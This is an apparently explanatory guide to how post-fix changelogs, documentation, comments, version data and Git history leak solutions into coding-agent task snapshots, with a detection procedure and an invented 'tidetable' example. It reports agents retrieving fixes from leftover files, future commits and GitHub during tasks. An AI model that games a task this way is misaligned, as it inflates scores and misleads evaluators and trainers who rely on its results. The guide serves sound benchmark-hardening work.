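# Changelogs, Documentation, Comments and Version Data That Post-Date the Fix in Repository Snapshots

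## How past bug fixes become tasks, and what counts as later material

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code in a software project. Many of the tasks that developers use to train and test these agents come from real bugs that the maintainers of public projects have already fixed. A task builder restores the project's files to their state before the fix, gives them to the agent with a description of the bug, and asks the agent to fix it.

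However, some of the files and programs around the agent date from after the fix. A release note, documentation page, code comment, version number or installed package can contain information that nobody had while the bug was open. An agent that finds this information may be able to copy or infer the answer, and the task then no longer measures or teaches bug fixing.

### From a merged fix to a task

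Most builders follow a procedure that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The team began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose and maintainers accept or reject. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests.

Each surviving pull request supplies the parts of a task. Git stores a project's history as a series of recorded states called commits. The commit on which the contributor built the change becomes the base commit, where the agent starts. Jimenez and colleagues used the change's edits to test files as hidden tests, which the agent does not see and which fail before the fix and pass after it. The remaining edits, which are the developers' own repair, became the reference patch, or model answer (many papers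 call it the gold patch). The text of the issue became the task description. Jimenez and colleagues included comments on the issue only if people had written them before the first commit of the fix, so that the description would not leak details of the solution.

To validate a candidate, the team ran the tests on the base commit, applied the reference patch, and ran the tests again. At least one test had to go from failing to passing.

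An agent works in an isolated environment, which a computer starts from a packaged file system called a container image. The task image holds the snapshot (the project's files as the agent receives them), the installed packages, the tools and the operating system. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised benchmark of 642 tasks, lists the other parts of a task: an instruction, the reference patch, the hidden tests, and a verifier, which is the program that runs the tests and reads their output. In this release, the reference patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. The empty patch check, which runs the hidden tests with no change made, confirms that the bug is present in the code that the tests exercise. It cannot detect text, so an image with a full account of the fix in its changelog would pass.

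When the agent stops, the verifier runs the hidden tests along with tests that passed both before and after the original fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the hidden tests check whether the agent repaired the bug, and the others check whether it broke something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, as in *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an account of training a small coding model.

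That single number lets the same construction serve both evaluation and training. Evaluators average it over many tasks to get a score, while trainers use it for reinforcement learning, which makes the behaviour in a model's successful attempts more likely. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,079 tasks of this form, built from 3,617 projects in 20 languages specifically for training.

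A leak that would inflate a score in an evaluation changes the model itself when it occurs in training. Kim and colleagues have the model attempt each task eight times, subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts fail and the eighth copies the fix from a leftover file. Ignoring the method's length penalty, the copying attempt receives a value of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The method applies an attempt's value to everything the model wrote during that attempt, so it reinforces the search for the leftover file along with the edit.

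### Three dates in one image

The task's cutoff is the time of the base commit, and nothing in the task image should reflect knowledge of the fix gained after that time. This is difficult to ensure because the parts of an image have different dates. The source tree dates from the base commit, and each installed package dates from its own release. The operating system's programs usually date from around the day the image was built.

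Git restores an old source tree exactly, but package installers choose the newest release that the project's requirements allow on the day of installation, unless the project pins its dependencies to specific versions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, call the result "dependency version drift". Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies*, give the example of a PHP project that accepts any 1.x version of a library. When the project was released, this requirement selected version 1.2, but years later it may select version 1.9. A lock file, which records the exact versions selected, would prevent this, but 82.9% of the releases they collected with a dependency list had no lock file.

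Builders also mix later material into older snapshots when they reuse one setup for many tasks. Jimenez and colleagues made one environment for each release version of a project, based on the latest task in that version. Badertdinov and colleagues worked out installation and test procedures once per project, also from the latest task, and applied them to all the older tasks. Both choices save a great deal of labour, but the setup for an old snapshot may include decisions that suited a newer one.

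The dates can be far apart, as this invented timeline shows. A project called *tidetable* prints tide tables and crashes when a measuring station has no readings. It requires the library *gridlib* and accepts any 1.x version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2021 | Base commit and cutoff. The newest *gridlib* is 1.2. |
| 9 March 2021 | The maintainers merge the fix for the crash. |
| 22 March 2021 | They publish *tidetable* 2.3.1, with the fix and a release note. |
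| 17 June 2024 | *gridlib* 1.9 comes out. |
| 12 October 2026 | A builder clones *tidetable*, returns its files to the base commit, installs the dependencies and saves the image. |

Every file in this image's source tree matches the base commit of 4 March 2021. But the *gridlib* beside it is more than three years newer, and the operating system's tools may be more than five years newer. Suppose the changelog of *gridlib* 1.9 mentions removing a workaround for the *tidetable* crash on empty stations, "fixed in tidetable 2.3.1". The agent could find that line with an ordinary text search, but an inspection of the project's own files would miss it.

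The image's build date alone can also reveal that a fix exists. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's copy of jq, but the image was built after the fix, so that copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem.

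### Later material and revealing material

Later material is anything in the task image that did not exist at the cutoff. Revealing material is anything that lets the agent learn that the bug has a fix, where the fix is, how the fixed code behaves, or what the patch contains. Material can meet either definition without meeting the other, so a builder who treats them as the same will delete the wrong things.

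A copyright line in *gridlib* that ends in 2024 is later material. An agent can infer from it that time has passed, but learns nothing about stations with no readings. By contrast, a roadmap file already in *tidetable* on 4 March 2021 contains the entry "return an empty table when a station has no readings". This entry reveals how the fixed code should behave, but it is legitimate because a developer fixing the crash that day could have read it. Removing it would make the task less like the work it represents.

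Kim and colleagues make the same distinction in their rubric for judging agents' runs. Text already present at the base commit does not count as hidden, even if it matches the reference patch, because a fix may simply move existing code or copy an existing pattern into a neighbouring file. Reading old commits to find out when a bug appeared counts as ordinary debugging. They treat content from Git history as a leak only if there is evidence that it post-dates the base commit, concerns the same issue, and influenced the agent's submission. A builder has no submission to examine, so only the first two conditions can be used to decide what to remove.

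### Four grades of revelation

Revealing material differs in how much of the answer it contains. Four grades are enough for practical use:

1. **A fix exists.** The jq case belongs here. The agent learned nothing about the repair itself, but according to Jain the discovery pushed it towards searching for the fix instead of deriving one.
2. **Where the fix is.** In another run that Jain reports, an agent asked the code-hosting site GitHub for the names of the files that the merged pull request had touched. Inside a task image, a changelog entry that names a function gives away the same thing.
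3. **How the fixed code behaves.** OpenAI describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which the issue reports only that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The hidden test demands a deprecation warning in exact words, including the version in which the argument will disappear. The developers settled on those words while they discussed the pull request, so the agent could hardly guess them. A later documentation page with the same notice could supply them.
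4. **The patch itself.** The agent reads the repaired code, whether from a future commit or from an installed copy of the project (a built or packaged version on disk, separate from the source that the agent edits).

The order reflects how complete the information is, but even material with a low grade can determine whether a model solves a task. Kim and colleagues kept one snapshot, reference patch and set of tests fixed and changed only the task description. Their small model never succeeded when the description left parts of the required behaviour unstated, and succeeded in half its attempts when the description defined that behaviour precisely. It succeeded every time with a 403-character description that named the class, the method, a failing input and the error message. The experiment covers a single task, and the short description also stated the expected result, so it does not isolate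 the value of knowing the location. It does show that a passage no longer than a long changelog entry can raise success from half of attempts to all of them, even when it contains none of the patch.

The value of grade three also depends on the hidden tests. A later account of the behaviour adds little if the tests check only what the issue already describes, but it may be the only way to get a reward if they require an exact message or an unstated default, as in the scikit-learn task.

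### Solution contamination

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, its overview by Hamin and Edelman, defines solution contamination as a case "where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". Under CAISI's longer definition, this information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting that the evaluation tries to imitate. For a historical bug, that setting is the project on the day of the base commit, so it includes the *tidetable* roadmap but not the *gridlib* 1.9 changelog.

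CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from training data contamination, in which the model's training data included benchmark data. Training data contamination can lead to training recall, where the model reproduces a fix it saw in training and needs nothing from the task image. In solution contamination, the answer is in the environment, and the agent obtains it by retrieval, meaning it finds an existing fix instead of working one out. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) calls this kind of leak "inference-time contamination". The two problems need different remedies. Using bugs newer than the model rules out training recall, but CAISI points out that solution contamination can still occur. Even a perfectly clean image does not prevent training recall.

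The agent's motive does not matter either. According to NIST's *Background* to the same work, a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it was doing so. An agent that opens a changelog to learn the project's conventions and finds the fix there spoils the result as much as one that searched for the fix.

Even without internet access, agents can find the answer if the environment contains it. CAISI names Git histories and leftover files as examples, and describes a case of its own in which agents found the solution to a security exercise in a configuration file that the task's setup had left accessible.

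Future commits in the Git history were the first widely reported leak of this kind, in SWE-bench and later, according to Dan and colleagues, in SWE-Bench Pro. They leak because a cloned repository contains commits up to the day of cloning unless someone cleans it, even when the visible files show an older state, as Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Deleting that history does not affect ordinary files. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model copied an implementation from a build directory, so build products, installed copies and parallel source directories had to be removed as well.

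## Taking the source tree from the right commit

Whether the project's own files contain text written after the fix depends mostly on how the builder produces the source tree. The builder can restore an old tree from the project's history, or take a repaired version and put the bug back into it. If the builder picks the right commit, every file in a restored tree is as it was before the fix. With the second method, only the lines that the builder changed look as they did before the fix.

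### Restoring an old commit

The simplest method is to check out the parent of the fix, the commit directly before it. If the maintainers made the whole fix in a single commit, the parent contains the project as it was before the fix, including the changelog and documentation.

Some maintainers record a fix with a merge commit, which has two parents: the main branch before the merge, and the last commit of the contributor's branch, which already contains the fix. Others replay the contributor's commits one after another on the main branch. Suppose the contributor to *tidetable* wrote the changelog entry in one commit and the repair, with its test, in the next. The parent of the repair still crashes on empty stations, so the empty patch check finds nothing wrong, but the changelog in that commit already describes the fix. The source tree should come from the commit before the whole series.

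Builders can avoid this problem by using the base commit that the code host records for each pull request, because that record refers to the target branch, not the contributor's. The target branch may move while a pull request is open, so the recorded commit may be neither the one from which the contributor started nor the last one before the merge. It is still suitable as long as it precedes every part of the fix and the reference patch applies to it. The builder should store the commit's full hash, since a branch name such as `main` points to a different commit whenever someone adds one.

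A builder can also choose the base by date. For each of two projects, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents*, took the last commit at or before a fixed moment and used it as the base for 50 later pull requests. An automatic check confirmed that all 100 had merged after that moment. They built their search indexes only from the frozen files, since an index built from a newer tree would also be later material. Their agents only had to name the files a change would touch. The method suits bug-fixing tasks less well, because the bug may not exist yet at the shared commit and the reference patch may not apply there.

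Release archives are a poorer source than a Git commit, partly because a lower version number does not always mean an earlier release. If the *tidetable* maintainers copied the fix to their older 2.2 series and published 2.2.4 in April 2021, that release contains the fix even though its number is lower than 2.3.1. Archives that maintainers package themselves may also include files that Git never tracked, such as built documentation pages.

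Whatever the source, the builder still has to deal with the Git history. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, note that shallow clones, archives and worktrees (extra working copies attached to one repository) expose different amounts of it. They clone the project, check out the buggy commit, delete the history, and start a new repository with that single commit. They advise all benchmark builders to document this step and preferably automate it.

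### Partial reversal

Starting from the repaired version is attractive because it already installs and passes its tests, so the builder only has to reverse the fix. SWE-gen, a tool that turns pull requests into tasks, uses a layout suited to this. According to SWE-Lego Live's *Core Concepts*, each task has a `bug.patch` in its environment folder and a `fix.patch` in its solution folder.

A fix commit usually changes more than code. Suppose the *tidetable* fix of 9 March 2021 changed four files, and the pipeline classifies them by path. It keeps the test for scoring, reverses the changes to the Python source, and leaves the other files as they were after the fix.

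| File | What the fix added | State in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| `tidetable/render.py` | A check for an empty list of readings | Reversed, so the crash is back |
| `tests/test_render.py` | A test with an empty station | Removed and kept as a hidden test |
| `docs/stations.md` | "A station with no readings produces a header row and no other rows." | Still there |
| `CHANGELOG.md` | "`render()` no longer crashes on stations with no readings." | Still there |

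The result is a tree that never existed in the project's history, containing both the bug and the announcement of its fix. From the changelog entry, the agent can learn that a fix exists and the name of the function. The documentation may be more useful. For example, if the issue reports only the crash but the hidden test requires the header row, an agent that returns an empty string stops the crash and still fails. The leftover sentence in the documentation specifies the header row, whereas the old roadmap entry, "return an empty table when a station has no readings", leaves that requirement unclear.

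Such a snapshot passes both validation checks that SWE-Lego Live describes: an empty patch check and a run of the tests with the reference solution.

The remedy is to reverse the commit's changes in every file, or to restore every file from the parent commit. This also removes comments and docstrings that the fix added to the source, which a person or model reversing the fix by hand can easily miss. The builder must also keep the bug patch out of the agent's reach, because the patch reverses the fix and so the lines it deletes are the ones the fix added.

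### Undoing an old change in today's code

Some builders go further and undo a years-old fix in the current version of the project. They do this so that one working environment can serve hundreds of tasks and nobody has to find out how to install old versions.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) call their version of this "PR Mirror". They prepared one image per project from its latest commit and collected pull requests that modified Python files. They first tried to reverse each patch with Git, but this failed for the large majority. To find out why, they inspected 100 patches from one project and found that most of the changes were still in the code, but other edits had moved the surrounding lines. So they gave a language model each pull request's changes and the current text of each file it had changed, and asked the model to rewrite the file without those changes. They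 skipped pull requests that changed more than eight files, and kept a result if it broke at least one passing test. Of 6,934 candidates, 2,344 became tasks.

In a trial, Yang and colleagues recreated 92 of 100 SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django. In 84 of those, the recreated bug broke the same tests as the original, and in the other eight it broke only some of them. The method therefore reproduces the behaviour of old bugs well.

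The method is weaker for text than for code. Its description covers every file that the patch changed, with no separate rule for documentation or changelogs. Taken literally, this means the model also receives any changelog that was part of the pull request, but the tests would not detect whether it left the entry in place. Files outside the pull request stay as they are, including later release notes, tutorials that show the repaired behaviour, and newer code that relies on it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the repository is "out of sync" with the old change, but they are concerned that the issue may no longer reproduce or its line numbers may be wrong. They suggest building the image from a commit closer to the issue's date, which would also reduce later text, though it would not remove entries from the fix itself.

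*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the same idea in three stages. It first tries to apply the patch in reverse, then tries to find the changed block in the modern file and swap the old block back in, and finally hands the case to an agent. On 621 bug fixes, plain reversal produced valid tasks for 13.0%, PR Mirror for 62.3%, and the full procedure for 80.5%. The block-swapping stage does not handle pure additions, so it cannot remove a new changelog entry that, as is normal, adds lines without replacing any.

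Qi and colleagues run the tests on the healthy code, the code with the bug, and the restored code, and require them to pass, fail and pass. They also compare the size of the original fix with that of the change that restores the modern code. This comparison might catch a partial reversal, but not reliably. Suppose a fix changes eight lines in one source file and adds two lines to a changelog, and the pipeline leaves the changelog alone. The restoring change then has half the files, half the edited blocks and 80% of the lines. If everything else matches, their weighting gives a score of about 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.65, so the candidate passes. With three non-test files, as in *tidetable*, the file ratio drops to one third, below their minimum of one half, so the candidate fails if the count includes documentation.

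Qi and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much such leftovers help agents. They ran four agents on both the historical and the reconstructed version of 900 tasks, and the agents succeeded in 1,478 of 3,600 attempts on each version. On the 500 bug fixes, no agent's success rate differed by more than two percentage points between versions. If text left in modern trees often gave agents a large advantage, the reconstructed versions should have been easier. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. Modern code may be harder to work in for other reasons, which would hide an advantage, and the historical versions may have leaks of their own.

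Dating individual statements is only a first step in cleaning these trees. In a 2026 tree with a 2021 bug put back, a sentence from 2024 may describe the fix or something unrelated, so the builder has to judge each passage by its subject.

### Removing a feature from a pre-fix tree

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks that tests whether agents write secure code. Each task starts from a commit that fixed a security flaw in a feature, such as a function that verifies passwords. The source tree comes from the previous commit, where the feature works but has the flaw. An agent then removes the feature with a patch that only deletes lines, and another agent writes a request for the missing feature.

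Zhao and colleagues choose the earlier commit for the deletion to keep information from the security fix out of the task. The agent that deletes the code sees the fix because it needs to know which code to remove, but its patch can only delete, so it can reveal only the extent of the deletion. The researchers then run the tests on three versions. With the feature removed, both the functional and the security tests must fail. The flawed version must pass only the functional tests, and the fixed version must pass both.

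This protects the security fix well, since no tracked file in the starting tree can reveal it. The feature is less protected because the starting tree dates from after it was written, so the documentation and changelog may still describe what the agent has to build. For SusVibes this matters little, as the task description already states the required behaviour and the benchmark is about security. Anyone who uses this method for ordinary feature tasks should treat such text as a sign that the feature was only partly removed. Zhao and colleagues also build the execution environment on the fix commit itself, so the image needs a separate search for build leftovers.

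### Fixes that arrive in pieces

All of this assumes that a fix has one date. Many do not, and the builder then has to decide what counts as "before".

A fix may be spread over several pull requests. The *tidetable* maintainers might stop the crash in one, correct the header row in the next, and update the documentation in a third. If the task is to repair the whole bug, the base commit must come before all of them. A builder who uses the base of the header-row change gets a tree that already contains the crash fix and perhaps its changelog entry. The tests still fail on an empty patch, as they should, because the header is wrong, so that check doesn't reveal the mistake. The tree would suit a smaller task about the header, but that task would need a different description from the original crash report.

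Backports are fixes that maintainers copy to an older release series, sometimes weeks after the original fix. A backport's parent commit can be a poor base because the maintainers already knew the solution by then, and the branch may contain text that mentions it. The safe rule is to set the cutoff by the earliest appearance of the fix on any branch. Git's `patch-id` command helps find copies because it computes an identifier from a change while ignoring line numbers and whitespace, but it misses copies that the maintainers had to adapt.

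Maintainers sometimes merge documentation before the code it describes. If they had merged the sentence about the header row on 1 March 2021, it would be in the true base commit of 4 March. Like the roadmap entry, it would be legitimate, so the builder should keep it and note in the task's records that the tree specifies the behaviour.

Le and colleagues report a harder case from bluemonday, a Go library that cleans HTML. The bug description identified the problem as a regression of an earlier issue. An agent with access to the full history searched for that issue's number, found the earlier fix, and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues class this as leakage but grant that a human developer would have done the same. The earlier fix is revealing but not later under the definitions used here, so the agent was debugging normally. Their single-commit repository removes this evidence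 along with any future commits. This approach is simpler to verify, but it makes regressions harder to investigate than they were for the original developers.

### Comparing tree digests

The strongest check on a restored tree is to compare its hash with the hash of the true base commit's tree. A hash, or digest, is a short string computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Git computes a hash for the content of each file, then for each directory from the names, permissions and hashes of its entries, up to the root. If two trees have the same root hash, their tracked files are the same.

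The hash of the commit itself will not do once the builder has replaced the history, because it also covers the author, the date and the parent. The tree hash does not, so a new single-commit repository should have the same one as the original. The comparison needs a separate, complete clone that the builder trusts, and should read the files on disk and not rely on what the image's own repository has recorded. With `BASE` standing for the full hash of the base commit:

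```
cd /image/tidetable
export GIT_DIR=/trusted/tidetable/.git
export GIT_WORK_TREE=/image/tidetable
export GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/check.index
git read-tree BASE
git add -A
git write-tree
git rev-parse 'BASE^{tree}'
```

The last two commands each print a hash, and the hashes should match. If they don't, `git diff --cached --name-only BASE` lists the files that differ. For the partially reversed *tidetable* commit, it would list `CHANGELOG.md` and `docs/stations.md`. Some mismatches are harmless, such as converted line endings or files that the builder removed on purpose, so it helps to keep a short list of intended differences and investigate anything else.

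A match shows that the tracked files are historical and that nobody has added other files that Git would normally pick up. It doesn't cover files that the project tells Git to ignore, which often include build products and generated documentation, or anything outside the project's directory, such as installed packages. If the project includes another repository as a submodule, the tree hash covers only the submodule's recorded commit, not its files on disk. A match is useful only if the commit is the right one, so the questions about merges and backports come first.

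When a builder puts a bug back into modern code, the snapshot has no historical tree to match. The builder can compare the snapshot with the modern base plus the intended reversal to confirm that nothing else changed, but the snapshot will still contain the base's text written after the fix.

*SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,661 cases that ask two kinds of question about a project's history. In 1,030 of them, the agent reads an issue and predicts which automated workflows the coming change would trigger. For these, Xiao and colleagues take the source tree from the base commit of the pull request that fixed the issue, ship it without a Git directory, and check it against the historical tree from which they computed the answer.

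In the other 631 cases, the agent must find the commit that introduced a bug, so it needs real history up to a cutoff. Xiao and colleagues compare the visible tree with a recorded digest, check that the correct answer lies within the permitted history, and confirm that an attempt to reach the next commit after the cutoff fails. They also look for stray references (named pointers to commits, such as branches and tags) and remnants of shallow cloning. They prepare packages from the same project one at a time so that material from one case cannot end up in another.

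Trying to access a forbidden commit is an easy check to copy. A builder who keeps Git history in the image can look up the fix commit by its hash and reject the image if Git finds it.

Besides these automatic checks, Xiao and colleagues screen release notes and other documents that name the commit at fault, and a person reviews every case for indirect leaks. In their history task, an authentic old document can reveal the answer, because the answer lies in the past. A digest cannot detect such a leak, since it only establishes which version of a file the agent has.

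## Finding later statements in changelogs, documentation and comments

When a source tree matches the digest of the true base commit, the builder doesn't need to date its tracked files. But much of the text in a task image has no such match. A modern tree with an old bug reintroduced has modern documentation, Git ignores built documentation pages, and installed packages often include their own changelogs. The builder has to find the statements in this text that were written after the cutoff, then decide which of them reveal anything about the fix.

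### Where the text is and what it gives away

*Code-QA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand code without its documentation, provides a useful list of places to look. Its builders delete the directories `docs/` and `doc/` and all files that match `README*`, `CHANGELOG*`, `CONTRIBUTING*`, `*.md` or `*.rst`. They find Python comments with Python's `tokenize` module. The builder of a bug-fixing task should search these places rather than empty them, since the original developers had documentation too. The list can miss changelogs, because some projects call theirs HISTORY, NEWS or RELEASES, according to Keep a Changelog, a widely used convention for such files.

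A changelog lists the notable changes in each version of a project. Its entries are short and written for users, so they usually show that a fix exists, and often where it is or how the program now behaves, but they rarely include code. Under the convention, a version's heading contains its number and date, as in `## [1.0.0] - 2017-07-17`. Maintainers add new entries to an "Unreleased" section at the top and rename that section when they publish the release. The heading therefore gives the release date, and the entries below it may have been written weeks earlier. They may also have been written much later, because the convention allows maintainers to reconstruct the record of past releases from the project's history, so an entry under a 2019 heading could date from 2024.

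In the Keep a Changelog format, each version number links to a comparison with the previous version, and the link addresses are at the bottom of the file. A builder who deletes only a later version's section therefore leaves its version number behind. Documentation generators can also put new text on old pages. According to Keep a Changelog's own changelog, the pages for older editions of the convention mistakenly displayed an example that followed newer rules.

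Some projects write each changelog entry in a separate small file, called a fragment, and combine the fragments at release time. In the *Tutorial* for towncrier, a popular tool for this, a file named `1234.bugfix` with the text "Fixed a thing!" becomes the entry "Fixed a thing! (#1234)". A fragment reveals as much as the finished entry, and a `misc` fragment can reveal more, because towncrier leaves its text out of the changelog and prints only its number.

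Fragments are hard to date. The tool normally deletes them when it builds the changelog, so a fragment in the tree usually describes a change since the last release. However, towncrier's *Release notes* record a `--keep` option, added in December 2022, that leaves them in place. The number in the file name may not reveal the date either. Iris, a Python library for earth-science data, uses the pull request number, while openSUSE's *Adding News Fragments* accepts an issue or pull request number. If a project uses issue numbers, the fragment for a later fix can have the number of an issue opened long before the cutoff. Fragments whose names begin with `+` have no number.

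Release notes announce a single release and often include upgrade steps. Code hosts keep the notes they generate in their own databases, as Keep a Changelog points out, so these notes get into an image only if somebody saves a copy there. Release notes are also incomplete. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of package upgrades, uses a model to assign each block of changed lines to an item in the release note, to documentation, or to "others", and then to search the "others" for meaningful changes in behaviour that the note omits. Even if a release note omits a fix, the rest of the tree may still reveal it.

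Reference documentation mostly reveals how the fixed code behaves, including default values, return values and error messages. Many Python projects generate it with Sphinx, which has markers for changes between versions. Sphinx Nefertiti's *Version changes* shows that the source line `.. versionadded:: 5.15` appears on the page as "Added in version 5.15". A scan needs to look for both forms, since a built page may contain only the second. Sentences without a marker are undated and may have been written long after the fix. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write documentation, contains 205 items that require a documentation change, and 66 of them began with a user reporting a gap. Its builders chose that mix, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice. But these items show how a description of the fixed behaviour can be added long after the fix, in an unrelated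 commit.

Migration guides explain how to move from one version to another, often showing old and new code side by side. If the fix changed an interface, the guide describes the new interface and may include much of the code that callers need to change. The two versions in the title give a rough date for the guide, although maintainers may add to it later.

Deprecation notices mark features that will be removed. The deprecation marker can include an explanation of what to use instead (Davis-Foster, 2021, *changeset.py*), so a notice may name the replacement function. It may also contain the exact wording that a hidden test requires, as in the scikit-learn task described earlier.

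Comments and docstrings (descriptions that Python programmers write inside the code) are next to the lines they explain. They can reveal anything from the location of a fix to its code, and they rarely have dates. The project's history can supply one. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical bugs, gives its auditing agent a Git search for commits that added or removed a given word. A builder can adapt it as follows, in a separate clone that the agent never sees. `BASE` is the base commit and `LATER` is the commit from which the modern text came:

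```
git grep -n -F 'header_only' BASE
git log -S 'header_only' --format='%h %cd' --date=short BASE..LATER
```

If the first command finds nothing and the second lists a commit, the word entered the project after the base commit. This works better for distinctive words than for whole sentences, because a small change of wording makes an old sentence look new.

### Comparing markers with the next release

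A development tree between two releases already documents features that will appear in the next one. Suppose the last release of *tidetable* was 2.3.0 and the maintainers were preparing 2.3.1. A contributor who added a `--unit` option after 2.3.0 would correctly have written "Added in version 2.3.1" in the documentation. A scan that compared markers with 2.3.0 would flag this line and the documentation of every other new feature. The scan should instead compare markers with the next release as identified in the base commit, for example in the project's version file. Only markers that name a later release are suspicious in themselves.

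The fix usually appears in the next release too, so its documentation also has the version number that the rule allows. The line "Changed in version 2.3.1: a station with no readings produces a header row" passes just as the `--unit` line does, although it did not exist at the cutoff. The builder therefore has to look up each marker for the next release in the base commit. If there are too many to check, the builder should start with those that mention the affected feature.

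### The scan, step by step

The builder first needs the cutoff, the next release, the highest issue or pull-request number in use at the cutoff, and the names and documentation that the reference patch adds. The steps below begin with patterns a script can match exactly and end with comparisons that take more judgement.

1. **Find release headings and dates after the cutoff.** This quickly locates whole sections of later text. It also flags legitimate entries that were under "Unreleased" at the cutoff, and irrelevant dates such as those in sample data. It misses undated text and entries that someone added to an old section.

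2. **Find version markers that name a release after the next one.** The search should cover "added in", "changed in", "deprecated since" and "removed in", along with the corresponding Sphinx source. Announcements of planned removals cause false alarms, and so do markers that refer to other software. "Changed in version 3.9" may be about Python.

3. **Find issue and pull-request numbers above the highest in use at the cutoff.** GitHub numbers both in a single sequence, so a reference to a higher number must be later. False alarms come from other projects' numbers, old numbers from a previous issue tracker, and colour codes such as `#112233`. A low number proves nothing, since people cite old issues for years.

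4. **Find names that the reference patch introduces.** If the patch creates a function and a tutorial already mentions it, the tutorial is probably later. Ordinary words such as `empty` produce many false alarms. A name may also have appeared earlier in a design proposal, or in the issue itself.

5. **Find passages that closely resemble the documentation part of the reference patch.** A script can look for shared runs of about six words, and a language model can look for paraphrases. Standard phrases cause false alarms, as does old text that the patch only moved or extended. It helps to compare against the lines the patch added, after subtracting any wording that was also in the lines it removed.

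The search for names should include code as well as prose. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in benchmarks that ask a model to complete a missing function. The builders delete the function but leave the code that calls it, and often its tests, and these reveal its signature and intended use. Ma and colleagues found that their retrieval agent could infer the implementation from these calls, which gave it unreasonably high scores. The same can happen when a builder puts an old bug back into modern code, because newer files may rely on functions that the fix introduced.

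The builder should remove a flagged line only if it was absent from the base commit and concerns this bug.

A person should make these decisions, or at least check them. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, engineers reviewed every possible defect flagged by automated audits. They rejected 26 claims that an instruction leaked the solution, more than for any other type of defect, and corrected 18 tasks in which such a claim was at least partly right. Those audits examined task instructions, not repository files, but the judgement is much the same. Automatically deleting every flagged passage would probably remove a good deal of legitimate text.

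### The scan applied to *tidetable*

Suppose a builder takes the source tree of *tidetable* 2.4.0, released on 7 September 2021, and puts the old crash back into `render()` without changing any text. The cutoff is still 4 March 2021, the next release is 2.3.1, and the highest number in use is 412. The fix, pull request 413, introduced the function `header_only()` and added one sentence to `docs/stations.md`. The maintainers later added a version marker before that sentence.

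The scan flags these nine lines:

| Location | Line | Reason for the flag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CHANGELOG.md`, under `[2.3.1] - 2021-03-22` | "`render()` no longer crashes on stations with no readings (#413)" | Heading date, number | Remove. It announces the fix and names the function. |
| `CHANGELOG.md`, same section | "Added the `--unit` option (#398)" | Heading date | Keep. The base commit has this entry under "Unreleased", where it should go back. |
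| `CHANGELOG.md`, under `[2.4.0] - 2021-09-07` | "Added Welsh month names (#447)" | Heading date, number | Harmless. It is later but has nothing to do with the crash. |
| `docs/api.md` | "Removed in version 3.0: `Station.data`" | Version marker | Keep. The base commit already has this advance notice. |
| `docs/stations.md` | "Changed in version 2.3.1: A station with no readings produces a header row and no other rows." | Overlap with the patch | Remove. It specifies the fixed behaviour. |
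| `tidetable/export.py` | "# render() handles empty stations since #413" | Number | Remove. It reveals that a fix exists and where. |
| `README.md` | "Works around gridlib #1874" | Number | Keep. The number belongs to another project, and the line is in the base commit. |
| `docs/embedding.md` | "Use `header_only()` for placeholder pages." | New name | Remove. It names a function that only the fix provides. |
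| `docs/roadmap.md` | "return an empty table when a station has no readings" | Overlap with the patch | Keep. The entry was there on 4 March 2021. |

Different steps found the four lines to remove. The line in `docs/embedding.md` has no date, version or number, so only the search for new names finds it. The line in `docs/stations.md` is probably the most useful to an agent, because it gives the exact output that the hidden test requires. The marker step doesn't flag this line because its rule allows lines that name the next release.

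The comment in `export.py` is also false in this snapshot because the builder has put the crash back. False statements like this are common when a builder puts an old bug back into modern code, and they can stand out more than true ones. An agent that reads the comment and then sees `render()` crash can infer that the code once worked and someone changed it.

### Notices that came before the change

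A statement about a future version may have been written before that version was released. Keep a Changelog advises maintainers to announce a deprecation in one release, remove the feature in a later one, and state in advance which version will remove it. The wording of such a notice doesn't show whether the removal has already happened. Davis-Foster defines the `versionremoved` marker as describing a feature that "was or will be removed", so "Removed in version 3.0" may have been in the documentation for years before version 3.0 existed.

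If the task is to carry out an announced removal, the notice is part of the specification that the original developers had, and deleting it would make the task unfairly hard. But maintainers revise such notices, for example to postpone the removal from 3.0 to 3.2 or to name the replacement once someone has written it. In that case the builder should restore the wording from the base commit instead of deleting the whole notice.

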